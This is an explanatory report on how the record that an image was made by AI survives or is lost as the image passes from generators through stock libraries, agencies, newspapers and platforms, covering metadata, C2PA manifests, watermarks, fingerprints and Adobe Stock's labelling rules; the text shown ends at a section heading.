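# How stock libraries, resellers, advertising agencies and platforms keep or lose the record that content was made by AI

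## The path from AI generator to viewer, and the signs of origin that travel along it

Content provenance is the record of what made a picture, video or sound recording, when it was made, and what people did to it afterwards. Several AI companies now record in the files their systems produce that AI made them. OpenAI, for example, puts two separate signs of origin into images from ChatGPT. But people often see such an image in a newspaper, an advertisement or a social media feed, after it has passed through a stock library and perhaps an agency or two. Businesses that pass on content they did not generate are *intermediaries*, and each transfer of content from one business or service to the next is a *hand-off*.

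A *mark* is a sign of AI origin, in the file or attached to it, that software can read. A *label* is a notice that a person can see or hear without special tools. An image newly generated by ChatGPT has marks but no label, unless the user asks for one. A newspaper picture captioned "made with AI" is labeled, though it may not carry a mark.

### An example: the flooded street

Suppose a designer asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded street. The company that runs the generator is the only business on the picture's path to the viewer that knows first-hand that AI made it. Everyone after the designer depends on a mark, someone's word, or a guess based on how the picture looks.

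The designer now uploads the picture as a contributor to a stock library, which licenses pictures to customers and shares the income. Adobe's *Submit generative AI content* requires Adobe Stock contributors to tick a box marked "Created using generative AI tools" and to leave the words "generative AI" out of the title. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* also forbid descriptions that imply a real news event, so the designer can write "Flooded residential street" but can't name a town that flooded last week. The designer must tick a second box to certify that the woman in the doorway is fictional. For each licence, the contributor receives 33% of the net price. Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* gives the example of $0.99 when the customer pays $29.99 a month for ten photos, and on the largest subscriptions the minimum falls to $0.33. At these prices, nobody can spend long checking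 the history of one picture. Adobe's moderators review the upload for quality, technical and legal problems, but the library learns about its origin mainly from the boxes the contributor ticked, plus any marks still in the file if the library looks for them.

A second agency may then take the picture from the library and sell it in a country where the library has no sales staff. Alamy, a British library, says that such distributors bring in 15% of its revenue. The distributor keeps a commission, and the contributor gets 20% or 40% of what reaches Alamy. Alamy refuses AI-generated images, so the picture of the flooded street would have to go through another library. dpa Picture Alliance in Germany distributes more than 300 million items from over 350 partner agencies, according to CEPIC's *Germany’s leading picture agency adopts IMATAG to track image usage* (2026). The Dutch news agency ANP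 handles about 60,000 images a day. Kaptur's *A question of trust*, by the picture-industry consultant Paul Melcher, explains that agencies cope by vetting a supplier once and then accepting what it sends, so a second agency knows only the information that arrived with the picture.

The buyer comes next, and might be a newspaper that wants the picture for an article on flood insurance or an advertising agency whose client sells the insurance. Alamy's average prices are $20 for online use and $500 for an advert. A buyer who goes directly to the library can see the library's own entry for the picture, but one who goes to the second agency sees that entry only if somebody copied it across.

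The newspaper posts its article on a social platform, which earns its money from advertising. The platform receives a copy of the picture, probably a smaller one, and whatever the newspaper chooses to declare about it. Finally, a user takes a screenshot and reposts it with the words "my street this morning". Nobody pays this user, who may know nothing about the picture beyond what the post showed.

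### The carriers of origin

Six signs of origin can carry along this path the information that content was made by AI, or help to recover it if it is lost. They differ in who creates them, where they are located and who can read them.

| Carrier | Who writes it | Where it sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Source Type | The generating or editing software; anyone with a metadata editor can change it | A text field inside the file | Anyone with software that shows photo metadata |
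| Content Credentials | The generating or editing software, which also signs them | Inside the file, or in a separate store | Anyone with a compatible checking tool |
| Invisible watermark | Usually the generator, sometimes an agency | In the pixels or the sound | Holders of the matching detector |
| Fingerprint | Whoever registers the content | In a registry outside the file | Anyone with access to the registry |
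| Catalogue flag | The contributor, by ticking a box | In the library's database | The library and its customers |
| Visible label | The generator, publisher, advertiser or platform | In the picture, or on the page around it | Anyone who looks |

The Digital Source Type and Content Credentials are both *embedded metadata*, descriptive data stored in the file but separate from the picture itself. The press standards body IPTC defines a short list of permitted values for the Digital Source Type. In IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, the value that fits the picture of the flooded street is "Created using Generative AI", and there are others for pictures edited with AI or assembled from several elements. IPTC recommends that the generating software write the value into the file's XMP data, a standard block of descriptive text. The block is unsigned, so a reader cannot tell who filled it in. The list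 also has a value for "Screen capture". A person who takes a screenshot of the flooded street and applies that value labels the new file accurately, but the label does not record that AI made the picture.

Content Credentials add the missing signature. C2PA (2025), the industry coalition behind the standard, describes a record (a *manifest*) with three components. Assertions are statements about the file, such as "created" or "edited". A claim connects the assertions to a signer, and a digital signature seals the whole record. One compulsory assertion is the *hard binding*, typically a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's bytes. To check the picture, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one, then verifies the signature and looks up whether a trusted authority vouches for the signer. If a single protected byte has changed, the hashes differ and the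 check fails, whether a forger repainted the street or a web server shrank the picture. Editing software that supports the standard avoids this problem by writing a new manifest that names the earlier version as an "ingredient", so the history grows with each edit.

Some checking tools accept only certain manifests. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that the Gemini app supports only version 2.2 of the format and later, and does not fetch credentials that an app has stored remotely. A buyer could therefore receive a picture with valid credentials and see none of them in Gemini.

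An *invisible watermark* sits in the picture itself. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that slightly changes the pixels after the generator has finished, and a matching decoder that later looks for those changes. The decoder produces a score for whether a watermark is present and can also recover a short hidden message. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* puts that message at 136 bits in the version for outside partners, which is enough for an identifier but not for an editing history. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) justifies using both metadata and watermarks on the grounds that metadata holds more detail and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

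SynthID watermarks are hard to check because there is no public decoder and checks run on the companies' own services. OpenAI now uses SynthID too, but Google says that Gemini can currently recognise only content from Google's own tools. If ChatGPT made the image of the flooded street, a picture editor would have to use OpenAI's checker rather than Gemini to look for the watermark. A watermark also doesn't always mean that an image was made by AI. dpa Picture Alliance is adding invisible identifiers to its whole catalogue, including ordinary camera photographs, mainly to trace unlicensed use.

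A *fingerprint* is a compact code that software computes from the visible content without adding anything to the file. A registry stores the code with a copy of the manifest. When a copy of the flooded street later turns up without its manifest, a service computes its fingerprint and searches for a close match. Because the match is approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review the result. A watermark can also serve as the search key, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* recommends combining the two. Both methods work only if somebody has already deposited the manifest.

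The contributor's tick creates the *catalogue flag*, a database entry that may not travel with the downloaded file. Its main use is in search, where Adobe lets customers include or exclude AI content. The filter works only if the flag is correct. In *GenAI asset in search results despite exclude generative AI filter*, maxj123 (2025) complained on Adobe's user forum that an AI picture had appeared despite the filter. Another member replied that search relies on the flag and blamed an error by the contributor.

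People can read a visible label without any tool. If the label is part of the picture, it stays until somebody crops it out or paints over it. If a platform displays it next to the picture, saved copies of the picture won't include it.

These carriers can also disagree when no one has lied. Suppose the contributor had started from a real photograph of a flood and used AI to extend the water at the edges. Adobe does not require contributors to tick the AI box for extending a background, but IPTC's list has a value for this operation, "Edited using Generative AI". The file would then carry a mark while the catalogue showed no flag, and both would be correct under their own rules.

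### What can happen at a hand-off

Each sign meets one of five outcomes when the picture changes hands.

- *Kept.* The library delivers the flooded street with its manifest intact, and the newspaper can still check it.
- *Turned into another form.* TikTok looks for Content Credentials in uploaded files and, where they indicate AI, shows its users a label.
- *Kept but not shown.* The credentials are still in the picture on the newspaper's website, but a reader without a special browser extension sees no trace of them.
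- *Dropped.* The newspaper's publishing system makes small copies for phones and leaves the metadata out.
- *Never there.* The generator wrote no mark, or the contributor did not tick the box.

A single hand-off can have more than one outcome. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid Content Credentials, and users can click it to see which tool made the picture and who signed the record. But according to IPTC (2026), the copy LinkedIn displays no longer contains the credentials, so anyone who saves the picture and sends it on passes along a file without them.

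The remedy for a missing sign of origin depends on why it is missing. Much of the loss is accidental. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the ordinary events that break or remove metadata. Better software settings would prevent some of this loss, and IPTC tells publishers to configure their publishing systems and delivery networks to preserve metadata.

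Other losses are deliberate and defensible. Metadata can reveal where a photographer stood or who supplied a picture, so IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping" to news publishers until tools for selective redaction become more widespread. The publisher strips all C2PA metadata at publication and adds a new manifest with only the facts it will vouch for. The reader's copy of the flooded street then carries a record of its AI origin only if the publisher adds it back. Adobe's rule on titles is also deliberate, and a buyer who sees only the title can't tell that AI was used.

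A picture's origin can also be falsely declared. In early 2026 the Iranian agency SalamPix supplied war pictures, some of them made or altered with AI, to the French agency Abaca Press. DW reports that the pictures then went to three German picture agencies and on to *Der Spiegel*. According to Kaptur, an Iranian photographer later admitted feeding pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the agency stream without flagging them. No software setting would have helped, because a person who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph can start with a file that has no mark.

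Someone who receives an unmarked file cannot tell which of these things happened, or whether the picture is a real photograph from a camera that writes no credentials. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* therefore tells users of the company's checking service to treat "not detected" as an absence of evidence, not as proof of human origin.

### Why origin matters, and what it leaves open

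AI origin determines whether some buyers can use a picture. The German press agency dpa generally prohibits AI-generated photos and videos in news, and *Der Spiegel* called them a clear taboo after the SalamPix affair, as reported in The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*. An advertiser may accept an AI picture but still has to know about rights, such as whether the generator's terms allow commercial use.

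Viewers have a simpler interest in knowing where an image came from, because people tend to take a photograph as evidence that the scene was once in front of a camera. Anyone who knows that AI made the image of the flooded street won't take it that way.

The person depicted may have the most at stake. If the designer had given the generator a photograph of a neighbour, the woman in the doorway would be a real person shown in a disaster that never happened. Adobe requires a signed release in that case. If the designer had not obtained one, a surviving mark of AI origin would be the neighbour's easiest way to show an editor that the scene is invented.

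A fuller record can also disadvantage some people. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the metadata can include locations and details about creators, some of whom do not want to be identified. It also warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can count against a picture, which is a problem for honest photographers whose equipment does not add it.

Whether a picture misleads is a separate question from whether AI made it. IPTC deliberately left the word "deepfake" out of its vocabulary, because its terms describe how a picture was made, not what its maker intended. The flooded street in the insurance advert illustrates a risk and need not deceive anyone about an actual flood. With the words "my street this morning" above it, the same picture would be a lie, but the AI mark in the file would be identical. Similarly, a user can post a ten-year-old photograph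 of a real flood as today's news, and the camera's signature will still be valid. Melcher makes the same point about a signed photograph of a staged event. He argues that every hand-off should include a check that the image is real and unmodified, and another that it shows what its caption states. A mark of AI origin helps with the first check, but for the second an editor still has to find out where and when the picture was taken, if it is a photograph.

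## How ordinary file handling removes marks

Suppose the newspaper receives the picture of the flooded street as a file 4,000 pixels wide, with its Digital Source Type, signed manifest and invisible watermark intact. An editor uploads it to the newspaper's content management system (CMS), the software that stores articles and builds web pages from them. A reader who saves the picture from the website may get a file with no metadata, even though nobody at the newspaper wants to hide anything.

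### From the newsroom to the reader's phone

The CMS makes smaller copies of the picture, perhaps 1,600, 800 and 400 pixels wide, because phones don't need the large one. For each copy, the software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, calculates a smaller grid and compresses it into a new file. The metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so it reaches the new file only if the software also copies it. When IPTC tested 15 social media sites in 2016, some kept the metadata if the picture stayed the same size but lost it if they rescaled the picture. Michael Steidl, IPTC's managing director at the time, suspected that the sites' own testers might not have noticed.

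Re-encoding a picture can also remove its marks, even if its dimensions stay the same. A website may compress a picture again at a lower quality so that the page loads faster, or convert it from PNG to a more compact format such as WebP. Each format stores metadata in its own kind of block, so a converter has to extract the metadata from one structure and rebuild it in another. A converter that does this for older metadata standards may not support C2PA.

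The newspaper's pictures usually reach readers through a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers keep copies close to the people who view them. Many CDNs also resize and convert pictures when a reader's device requests them, which can remove their credentials. An editor who checks the file in the newspaper's archive may therefore find valid credentials while every copy that readers receive has none. To check what readers receive, the editor has to test a file downloaded from the public page.

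When someone takes a screenshot, the phone saves the pixels on its display as a new picture. None of the original file's metadata carries over, even if the newspaper carefully preserved it.

An invisible watermark and a fingerprint depend on the picture itself, so they can outlast all of these steps, including the screenshot. But compression throws away fine detail, so it can erase a faint watermark. Cropping removes part of the watermark's pattern and shifts the rest, and it can also change a fingerprint. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) describes an open standard called ISCC, which shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey dots and computes its code from those. Reducing the flooded street from 4,000 pixels to 400 hardly changes that tiny version, but cutting off the left third changes nearly all of it.

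A notice printed into the picture shrinks with it. Letters 40 pixels high in the large version are 4 pixels high in the smallest, too small to read. The catalogue flag stays in the library's database and does not go with the file.

### Why a copied manifest fails

Some software does copy the manifest into the new file, but the credentials still fail. The manifest contains the hash of the large file, and the 400-pixel copy has a different hash because its bytes are different, even though both images show the same street. The newspaper can calculate the new hash but can't write it into the old manifest, because the AI company's signature covers that entry and only the AI company has the private key to sign it again.

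The newspaper's software therefore has to add a new manifest and sign it with the newspaper's certificate or the software maker's. A reader who checks the small copy then trusts the AI company that AI made the picture, and the second signer that only the size has changed since.

A harmless small copy that keeps an outdated manifest without a new signature looks as suspicious as a forgery. Without the manifest, it looks like most other pictures on the web, so a developer who has no signing system and wants to avoid false alarms has a reason to drop the manifest.

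### Deleting metadata on purpose

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, say that social platforms strip metadata to protect privacy and save bandwidth. Bandwidth matters most for small copies, because the certificates in a manifest stay the same size when the picture shrinks. They take up a much larger share of a 400-pixel file than of the original, and a popular website sends that file millions of times.

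IPTC also defends making C2PA metadata "removable by design", arguing that forcing files to keep it might harm compatibility and take control away from users.

A website could easily delete the photographer's location from ordinary metadata and keep the AI entry, because the two are separate fields and no signature covers them. In a signed manifest, deleting one statement makes the manifest fail validation unless the software supports redaction, which not all tools do well yet. A firm that wants to protect a photographer's location must therefore often either keep the whole manifest or delete all of it.

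### How many published pictures have a manifest

IPTC runs a crawler called Metawatch, which fetches pictures from websites and checks each file for a manifest. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, the run of 1 July 2026 found manifests in 15 of 6,845 pictures, or 0.22%. Earlier runs found four on 19 May (0.09%), five on 3 June (0.10%) and 15 on 15 June (0.22%). With counts this small, the whole increase could come from a few sites starting to use signed pictures or from a change in the sample.

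Four of the 15 pictures were on IPTC's own website, where it signs every image in its blog posts. The other 11 were on seven news sites, including Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, Le Pays in Chad and The Kathmandu Post in Nepal. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker or news agency had signed any of them. Thirteen manifests were valid, and one had an expired certificate. The remaining manifest no longer matched its picture, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the image.

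Most of the 6,845 pictures may never have had a manifest, so Metawatch's figure of 0.22% doesn't mean that websites stripped manifests from the other 99.78%. The figure depends on two unknown rates, the share of pictures that ever had a manifest and the share of those that kept it. It would be the same if 0.22% of the pictures had one and every site preserved it, or if 4.4% had one and the sites removed 95% of them. Metawatch also looks only inside the file, so it would miss a watermark or a manifest in an online store. A manifest signed by Adobe or Canva may also belong to an ordinary photograph that someone edited. To measure loss, researchers have to start with marked files and follow them, as some have done on social platforms.

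### Generators that write no mark

How many AI images are marked to begin with depends on the generators. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, from ChatGPT to small mobile apps. They made at least two images with each and saved them with the download button where there was one. They then inspected the metadata, ran C2PA's checking tool and applied the two watermark detectors they could obtain. They found marks on images from 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those systems marked only some of their images. They could have missed undisclosed watermarks, so the true share may be higher.

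Most of the systems that marked their images belonged to large companies. Eight of the ten firms that used their own model in their own app marked them, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of the 40 ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, two developers that include a watermark in some of their own software. Once another firm had built an app on one of these models, the researchers often could no longer find the watermark. In such cases the mark is lost before the picture reaches a library.

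Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata and eight used a watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Six of the eight watermarks were found with the detector from a single open-source library, invisible-watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues later tested two of that library's methods by saving marked pictures as JPEGs at quality 75, a common default. With DWT-DCT-SVD, 97.4% of the watermark's bits were still read correctly. With DWT-DCT, the figure was 51.8%, when guessing would give 50%, so one ordinary save can erase the watermark of an app that uses this method.

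Newer tests of the biggest tools found marks more often. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular generators and found a machine-readable mark in 15. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. This 88% rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 38%, because the earlier sample included dozens of small apps. *AI Watermarking* (2026), an overview of the technology and the policy debate, calls marking "limited but growing" and says it is most common for images.

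In the later test, metadata was the only machine-readable mark that the researchers found for six of the ten generators, although their four checking tools could have missed a watermark that has no public detector. If there was no watermark, a small copy that a CMS makes without the metadata has no machine-readable sign of AI.

### What a viewer can conclude from a missing mark

An invented example shows how these losses add up. The flooded-street file goes from the designer to the library, then to the second agency, the newspaper and the social platform, which makes four hand-offs. If each hand-off has a 0.8 probability of keeping the mark, the probability that the mark reaches the viewer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. More than half of the marks would be lost, even though each business loses only one in five.

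Now suppose the viewer's feed has 1,000 pictures, 300 of them made by AI. Every AI picture started with a mark and has gone through the same four steps, and no real photograph has a mark of AI origin. About 123 AI pictures still have their mark and 177 have lost it. The viewer therefore sees 877 unmarked pictures, the 177 and the 700 photographs. The probability that an unmarked picture is AI-made is 177/877, or about 0.20, compared with 0.30 before the viewer looks for a mark, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is real.

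If *a* is the share of pictures made by AI and *s* is the probability that a mark survives, the probability that an unmarked picture was made by AI is *a*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *as*).

Multiplying the four probabilities assumes that the losses are independent, so that a mark's surviving three hand-offs doesn't change its chance of surviving the fourth. But businesses often use the same software, so a file that keeps its mark at one may keep it at all of them. The table holds the share of AI pictures at 30% and varies the other assumptions.

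| Assumption | AI pictures that still have a mark | Unmarked pictures that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Each hand-off loses 20% of marks, independently | 41% | 20% |
| The same 20% of files fail at every hand-off | 80% | 8% |
| A different 20% of files fail at each hand-off | 20% | 26% |
| One hand-off always strips the mark | 0% | 30% |
| Independent losses, but only 38% of AI pictures had a mark to begin with | 16% | 27% |

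If one business always strips the mark, the viewer learns nothing from its absence and is back at 30%. Better software at the other three would not change that. The last row uses the 38% from the 2025 test of generators. That figure is a share of systems, not pictures, and the most popular systems, which produce most pictures, were more likely to mark them.

When every mark is gone, the viewer can still try an AI detector, which looks for traces of generation in the pixels. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) speculates that the company's own detectors are right about 95% of the time on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. It also cites research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on difficult tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says such tools have limited success, and calls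 watermarks and metadata useful although people can remove them.

### Keeping the manifest valid

The most direct fix is to stop stripping metadata. IPTC says that most delivery networks have a setting to preserve it, and some can preserve C2PA data specifically. That is enough if the network passes the file on unchanged. If it also resizes the picture, the preserved manifest no longer matches and someone has to sign the resized file. IPTC therefore tells publishers to sign every size their CMS produces. For the flooded street picture, the publisher would sign the original and each of the three smaller copies, and the delivery network would pass on all four unchanged.

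A certificate for a publisher's identity costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. IPTC expects most of the expense to come from connecting the signing system to the newsroom's production software. Young and colleagues suggest that social platforms should also explore adding a new manifest when they transform an upload. These measures help only until the file reaches the next business, because the newspaper can't control what others do with the file.

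### Looking up a lost manifest

The second repair uses a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy of the manifest after a file has lost its metadata. The person checking the file first has to know which database to search. On 16 September 2026, C2PA's list of recognised methods had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks and nine fingerprints. According to IPTC, C2PA currently requires checking tools to query every watermarking system on the list. One proposal is to add a second, open watermark that identifies the right system. Adobe's TrustMark could do this. Because its method is public, anyone can reverse the watermark, so IPTC recommends it only against accidental loss.

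Kazempourradi and colleagues at Original Pictures Technologies ran the most detailed recent test of such methods. They put marked pictures through ordinary operations such as JPEG compression, shrinking and cropping, then tried to read the watermarks. Of 25 image configurations, 18 met their minimum standard, which included keeping at least 95% of the watermark's bits after a JPEG save at quality 75.

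PixelSeal, the best overall, kept 98.8% of its bits after that save, enough to confirm a known identifier in every picture. But all 256 bits came back correctly in only 31.8% of the pictures. Confirming a known identifier is enough for a library that wants to check whether a picture is its own number 4,711. A newspaper with an unknown picture has to read the full identifier, and a single wrong bit gives the wrong one. The remedy is a stronger watermark or an error-correcting code, which uses extra bits to repair damaged ones. TrustMark has such a code, and at default strength its Q version recovered the exact identifier from every picture after the same save.

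Cropping did far more damage. With only the middle half of the width and height left, every version of TrustMark did no better than guessing. A picture desk that crops a wide street scene to a single figure could easily remove that much.

Watermark detectors also raise false alarms. TrustMark's own detector reported a watermark in 2.1 to 4.4% of checks on unmarked pictures, depending on the version. At those rates, it would wrongly flag 15 to 31 of the 700 real photographs in the invented feed of 1,000 pictures, where 123 AI pictures have a surviving mark. The researchers advise checking for a specific identifier instead. This largely avoids the problem, but again someone must know which identifier to expect.

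The main difficulty with fingerprints is the size of the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their threshold so that one in ten million comparisons between unrelated pictures produced a false match. With 98,985 registered images, that is about one false match per hundred searches for an unregistered picture. At the same threshold, a registry as large as dpa Picture Alliance's catalogue of 300 million items would return about 30 false matches for every such search. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true copies.

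At the one-in-ten-million setting, the best method licensed for commercial use found 65.0% of the altered copies. Methods trained on data restricted to non-commercial use found up to 75.5%. Most false matches came from near-copies in the product catalogue used for testing. Stock libraries also hold many near-copies, such as 20 frames from one photo shoot. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot give high-confidence results and become expensive at scale, partly because a person has to review the matches and needs stored thumbnails for this. They see a use for fingerprints in manual investigations.

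### Marking in two layers

Watermarks and fingerprints fail on different pictures, so a service can gain by using both. In the benchmark, at least one of the two worked on 69% of altered image copies. The alterations included meme captions, heavy crops and pasting the picture onto another photograph, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday web handling.

The registry has to hold the fingerprint of the watermarked version, because adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint of 62.0% of the images so much that it no longer matched the original's. An agency that later adds its own tracking watermark, as dpa Picture Alliance is doing, could stop an image from matching a fingerprint registered earlier, depending on the methods used. A faint watermark could also be readable on a company's server but not on an editor's laptop. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that two common types of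 processor convert colours slightly differently, which flipped some watermark bits.

Their test covered only openly available methods, which excluded SynthID, the watermark that Google and OpenAI use. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, lists SynthID's robustness for images as above 99% under common edits. In the uploads by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the signals that survived on the platforms were mainly those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can read.

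Google and OpenAI have chosen to combine signed metadata with a watermark, and the EU's Code of Practice recommends doing so for AI-generated content. If the watermark in the invented example has a 95% chance of surviving each hand-off, it has an 81% chance of surviving all four. If it also fails independently of the metadata, at least one of the two reaches the viewer in 89% of cases, and the probability that an unmarked picture is AI-made falls from 20% to about 4%. This helps only people who can use the right detector, because to everyone else a picture that has lost its metadata still looks unmarked.

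A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one that has stayed in the file. Young and colleagues considered a favourable case in which Microsoft generates and signs a picture online, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. They examined 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get, and only 20 justified high confidence. In those 20, either the manifest is still in the file and matches it, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The newspaper's 400-pixel copy meets neither condition, because resizing has changed the hash. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the others.

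This rule is sensible for checking authenticity in general, since a small edit can change what a picture shows. But it is stricter than necessary for telling whether AI made the picture, because a resized AI image was still made by AI. If a picture editor follows a watermark to a stored manifest, sees a thumbnail of the same flooded street and reads "Created using Generative AI", the editor has enough reason to call the supplier, even if the hash doesn't match.

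A viewer who had the watermark but not the manifest could conclude much less. Someone might use an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from a real photograph of a flood, and the tool may add the same watermark it puts into fully generated pictures. Young and colleagues warn that people could do this deliberately to discredit a real photograph. As a defence, they suggest showing which part of the picture changed, which the manifest records.

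## Stock libraries: the contributor's declaration, the search filter and the downloaded file

A stock library can ask its contributors where their pictures come from, so it doesn't have to rely on marks that a file may already have lost. But the catalogue flag is based on the contributor's answer, so a buyer has to trust that the contributor told the truth and that the library passes the answer on.

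### What Adobe asks the contributor

Adobe's *Generative AI photo submission guidelines*, updated on 2 September 2026, still require contributors to tick the AI box for a picture made entirely by AI. Adobe also tells them not to describe the picture as a "3D render" unless it is one.

Many pictures are part photograph and part AI. Contributors must tick the box for these if they used the generative tools in Photoshop or Illustrator to add or change the main subject. Adobe's examples include adding a person or animal, significantly changing a human subject, and recolouring the main object. Contributors may leave the box empty if they only extended or recoloured the background, removed a protected design, or removed distracting objects or people.

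That last exemption is the most doubtful. Suppose a contributor photographs a real flooded street and uses AI to erase two rescue workers in a boat. The contributor could reasonably call the workers a distraction and leave the box empty, yet the picture now shows a street where nobody has come to help. Adobe's rule suits a designer who wants an attractive illustration better than an editor who wants evidence.

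Adobe keeps generative AI out of Illustrative Editorial, its separate collection for editors, because the collection requires "authentic, unmodified depictions of real-world subjects". The picture with its rescue workers removed should fail that test too, whether or not it is flagged. But editors can also search the main collection, where Adobe sells AI pictures alongside photographs.

### How Adobe checks the answers

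In *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use*, an October 2025 post on Adobe's forum, Al Yonder (2025) described working on an environmental documentary series that could not use AI images. Al Yonder had downloaded previews of ten videos and found, on closer inspection, that at least three were AI-generated. These had nearly gone into the final cut.

Abambo, a forum volunteer, replied that Adobe checks every asset. Abambo said the checkers refuse many as AI-generated, including some that aren't, but still let some AI-generated assets through. Abambo added that Adobe blocks contributors who repeatedly submit AI-generated assets without flagging them, and agreed that the checking could be better.

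The volume of uploads explains much of the difficulty. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated*, the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found that Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025. At ten seconds each, reviewing a month's AI images would take about 80,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for 500 people. Waiting times for new pictures sometimes passed two months. In mid-May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits that depend partly on a contributor's past acceptance rate and sales.

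Software is faster, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose a million pictures arrive with the box empty and 50,000 of them are AI. Microsoft's researchers guessed that their own detectors are right about 95% of the time in favourable conditions. Such a detector would catch 47,500 of the AI pictures. It would also wrongly flag 47,500 of the 950,000 others, so half of the pictures it flagged would not be AI.

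It is hard to disprove an accusation that an image is unlabelled AI work. In the forum thread *Non Ai images got rejected* (2025), a contributor said that Adobe had refused designs drawn by hand in Photoshop because they lacked the AI flag. The contributor had not saved the layered working file for one of the designs and offered to redraw it step by step.

### How much of the library is AI

Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5% of the collection. By April 2025 there were 313 million AI images and 342 million others, an AI share of about 48%. Adobe disputed that percentage. The newest count is in *Image Market* (Bauernschmitt, 2026), a study of the German picture trade. A search of Adobe Stock on 9 March 2026 returned 894.4 million items, of which 432.5 million, again about 48%, were flagged as AI.

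If the two counts cover the same kinds of file, the library has added about 11 million flagged AI images a month since April 2025, far fewer than at the start of that year. The unflagged part of the collection grew just as fast, by 120 million, although it had taken two decades to reach 342 million. Some of that growth could be undeclared AI content, and some could come from videos and templates that only the later count included.

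Both counts include only images that contributors declared as AI-made by ticking a box. If the contributor left the box empty, an AI image is counted with the rest of the library.

### What the search filter excludes

Adobe's "Exclude Generative AI" filter relies on the box that contributors tick to declare AI-generated content. It therefore lets through pictures with an AI-generated background, as well as pictures whose contributor forgot to tick the box or lied.

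Some of the failures look easy to prevent. The item that maxj123 found in November 2025 with the filter on had "AI generative" in its title, so a simple text search could have caught both the forbidden wording and the missing flag.

On 3 September 2026, in the thread *This is AI and not correctly labeled* (2026), another buyer reported an apparent AI picture that the filter had let through. A volunteer replied that the picture probably predated AI labels, which did not exist before 2023. But its asset number, 2167794327, is about twice that of maxj123's AI-made item. If Adobe numbers its assets in order of upload, the picture was uploaded after that item, when the box already existed.

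A designer who joined Al Yonder's thread in February 2026 excluded AI from searches for images and vector drawings and still found many AI results. Some were AI pictures badly converted into vectors, which the designer sometimes had to redraw completely. Adobe had introduced a "Report Issue" button for such problems. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* described it as a direct line to a human reviewer. But the designer said the form offered only two reasons for a report, people's names and intellectual property, and neither fits a missing AI flag.

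These complaints can't show how common the problem is, because buyers don't post on a forum when the filter works. But even a low error rate matters to someone who needs many pictures. If 1% of unflagged pictures were made by AI, a project that used 50 of them, picked at random, would have a 39% chance of including at least one AI picture (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

In Bauernschmitt's survey in early 2026, 23.6% of 225 German picture buyers said that they or their publication had at some time published AI images or videos unintentionally, compared with 18.6% of 226 a year earlier. The rise could be due to chance. The true figures are probably higher, since people can report only the mistakes they have discovered. The survey had no question about where the images and videos came from, so the share from stock libraries is unknown.

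### What the downloaded file carries

If the designer made the flooded street with Firefly, Adobe's image generator, Adobe automatically attaches Content Credentials to the picture, provided that Firefly generated all of it. The picture then has a signed mark when it reaches the library. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* lists Adobe Stock among the products where these credentials are available.

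The customer might receive the designer's manifest, a new one signed by Adobe, or a file with no mark at all. Adobe's submission rules don't promise that the customer's copy will keep the mark, and there seems to be no published test. Anyone with a contributor account and a subscription could find out by uploading a marked picture, licensing it and comparing the two files.

A newspaper that wants to keep the catalogue flag has to record it when licensing the picture, because staff who later find the file in its archive won't see Adobe's page.

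A written record can also go out of date. *The benefits of tagging your AI generated content*, from Freepik, another large library, explains that contributors can add the AI tag after a picture has gone on sale. Customers who downloaded the picture before it was tagged have a record that doesn't show it was made with AI.

Marks could also set the flag automatically at upload. In June 2024 a contributor asked on Adobe's forum how to do this, in *Metadata to set Created using Generative AI tools checkbox automatically* (2024). Adobe's upload page already read titles and keywords from the file. The contributor had written IPTC's value for AI-generated content into the file's Digital Source Type field, "but with no luck so far". Adobe's 2026 instructions still tell contributors to tick the box themselves.

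### Other libraries' rules

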